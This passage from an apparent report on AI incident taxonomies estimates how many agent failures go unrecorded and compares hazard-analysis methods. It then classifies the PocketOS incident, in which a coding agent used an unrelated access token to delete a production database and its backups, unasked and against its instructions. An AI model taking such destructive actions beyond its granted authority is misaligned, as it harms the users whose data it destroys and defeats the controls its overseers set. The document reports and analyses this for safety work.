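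Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title. AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, with six in both, so there were 30 different incidents. AIAAIC therefore held six of the other database's 16, or 37.5%. If it held the same share of all such incidents, its 20 would be 37.5% of the total:

N = 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

About 23 incidents would then be in neither database. This estimate is rough, since an overlap of five incidents would give a total of 64 and an overlap of seven would give a total of 46.

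The estimate is also probably too low as a count of all such failures, because both databases rely on the press. Suppose there are 100 incidents and journalists report 40 of them. If each database independently lists 20 of those 40, about 10 will be in both. The formula then gives about 40, the number journalists reported, and leaves out the other 60, which could not have appeared in either database.

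The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when two records of the same incident are not matched. For example, AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion is "AI coding assistant deletes company database". If the other database used the word "agent" in its title for the same event, a comparison of titles would miss the match.

The team's wider search suggests that matching records across the two databases is a problem. Its 979 records included only 29 duplicates, an overlap of about 3%, compared with 20% in the smaller check. With those numbers, the formula gives more than 7,000 incidents. The searches may have found many incidents in only one database, or the team may have missed duplicates and so counted some of the 695 incidents twice.

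### Whether analysts find more hazards

A taxonomy could pass both of these tests and still not help a design team. To find out, researchers would need to give comparable teams the same AI system, some with the taxonomy and some without, and count the valid hazards each team finds. Very few such experiments on AI systems, if any, have been published.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took longer for analysts with little or no experience. The result supports some of the claims made for STPA, but it is weak evidence of how experienced engineers would analyse a trained model, because the participants were students and the software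 was conventional.

For AI, most of the evidence comes from case studies. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. One researcher then led both analyses for each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others, and using it to make art. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, and three colleagues commented on the drafts.

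The team found functional, social and ethical problems with both methods, even though it knew little about how the models worked internally. But the study can't show which method found more. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the next. The results also came in different units, since FMEA produced failure modes with risk scores and STPA produced unsafe control actions with safety requirements. There was also no comparison with a team that simply discussed what might go wrong.

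Other publications have similar limits. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys earlier applications and finds that most consider only operation after release. It proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on case studies including automatic emergency braking. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports on practical use of an FMEA adapted to machine learning and calls the method "proven". Such experience is a good reason to try a method, but it can't show how many of the hazards a team would have found without it.

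The time and expertise these methods require also affect whether anyone uses them. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), earlier researchers found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lack the expertise it requires.

A company can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams analyse the same design separately, one with a taxonomy and one without. Suppose they find 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common. Together they have found 36, and capture-recapture suggests a total of 40, so about four remain. The company should treat that as a minimum, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The 12 hazards that only the team with the taxonomy found give a rough idea of what the taxonomy added, though that team may simply have been better.

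### The PocketOS deletion under four schemes

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for managing car-rental bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with a login credential. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups in the same volume.

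Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

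The table applies one scheme of each kind to the agent's action. All the labels are illustrative except the last, which Wang and colleagues use.

| Scheme | Likely label | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Unintended function | The agent acted without a command | Whether anyone could undo the action |
| Hazard contribution | Unexpected, with error | The action left a live service without its data | Weaknesses in Railway's interface, which is not an AI component |
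| Cause | Unintentional, with several causes | The broad token, the missing delay and the agent's choice of action | What people could see or stop |
| Interaction | No timely intervention | Nobody could react within nine seconds | Why the agent chose to delete the volume |

Two analysts could disagree about every row.

In Campean and colleagues' scheme, the label depends on which function the analyst has in mind. If the function is "repair the login in the test environment", the agent did not perform it, and "no function" fits as well as "unintended function". If the analyst examines Railway's interface, the interface carried out a valid command, so it did not fail. Analysts need to agree on the function before they compare labels.

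**Hazard contribution.** Smith and colleagues judge accuracy against a reference, but this case has no obvious one. The deletion was wrong compared with Crane's request, but if the reference is the reward used in training, an outside analyst can't tell how the deletion would have scored. Whether it was "unexpected" is also debatable. PocketOS did not foresee it, but somebody had anticipated the danger, because the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested.

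Accounts of the cause differ. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab also emphasises the agent's misreading of its task. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has an automated classification that lists AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. A narrower token or a different decision by the agent would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. An FMEA row should therefore list all of these causes.

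When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation deserves less weight because the model generated it after the event, and it may not describe what led to the command.

**Interaction.** "No timely intervention" applies only if the failure was visible. If Crane saw nothing until the data had gone, "failure goes undetected" might fit better. "Boundary violation" applies because nobody had asked for a deletion, and "overextension of delegated authority" applies because a token for managing domains was used to delete data. "Insufficient control" is also reasonable, since the ban on destructive actions did not prevent the deletion, as in the Replit case. Because the scheme allows several labels, two analysts could both choose defensible ones and still have low agreement, as measured by kappa.

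The method of Larwood and colleagues starts from exchanges between people and AI. There were none between the start of the task and the deletion, so the diagram would have no interaction point to examine there. Their question about the user's intentions would not help either, because PocketOS was using the tool for ordinary coding work. An analyst would have to notice that the diagram had no arrow for a request for approval before the deletion.

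The right label can also change over time. On 25 April, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were missing recent bookings, so "no effective repair" was a fair description. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then recovered the data. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss but not the recovery. The entry also lists real estate among the industries affected, although most of Crane's customers rent out cars. Analysts who record the date and sources behind each label can tell whether they disagree about the categories or have read different accounts.
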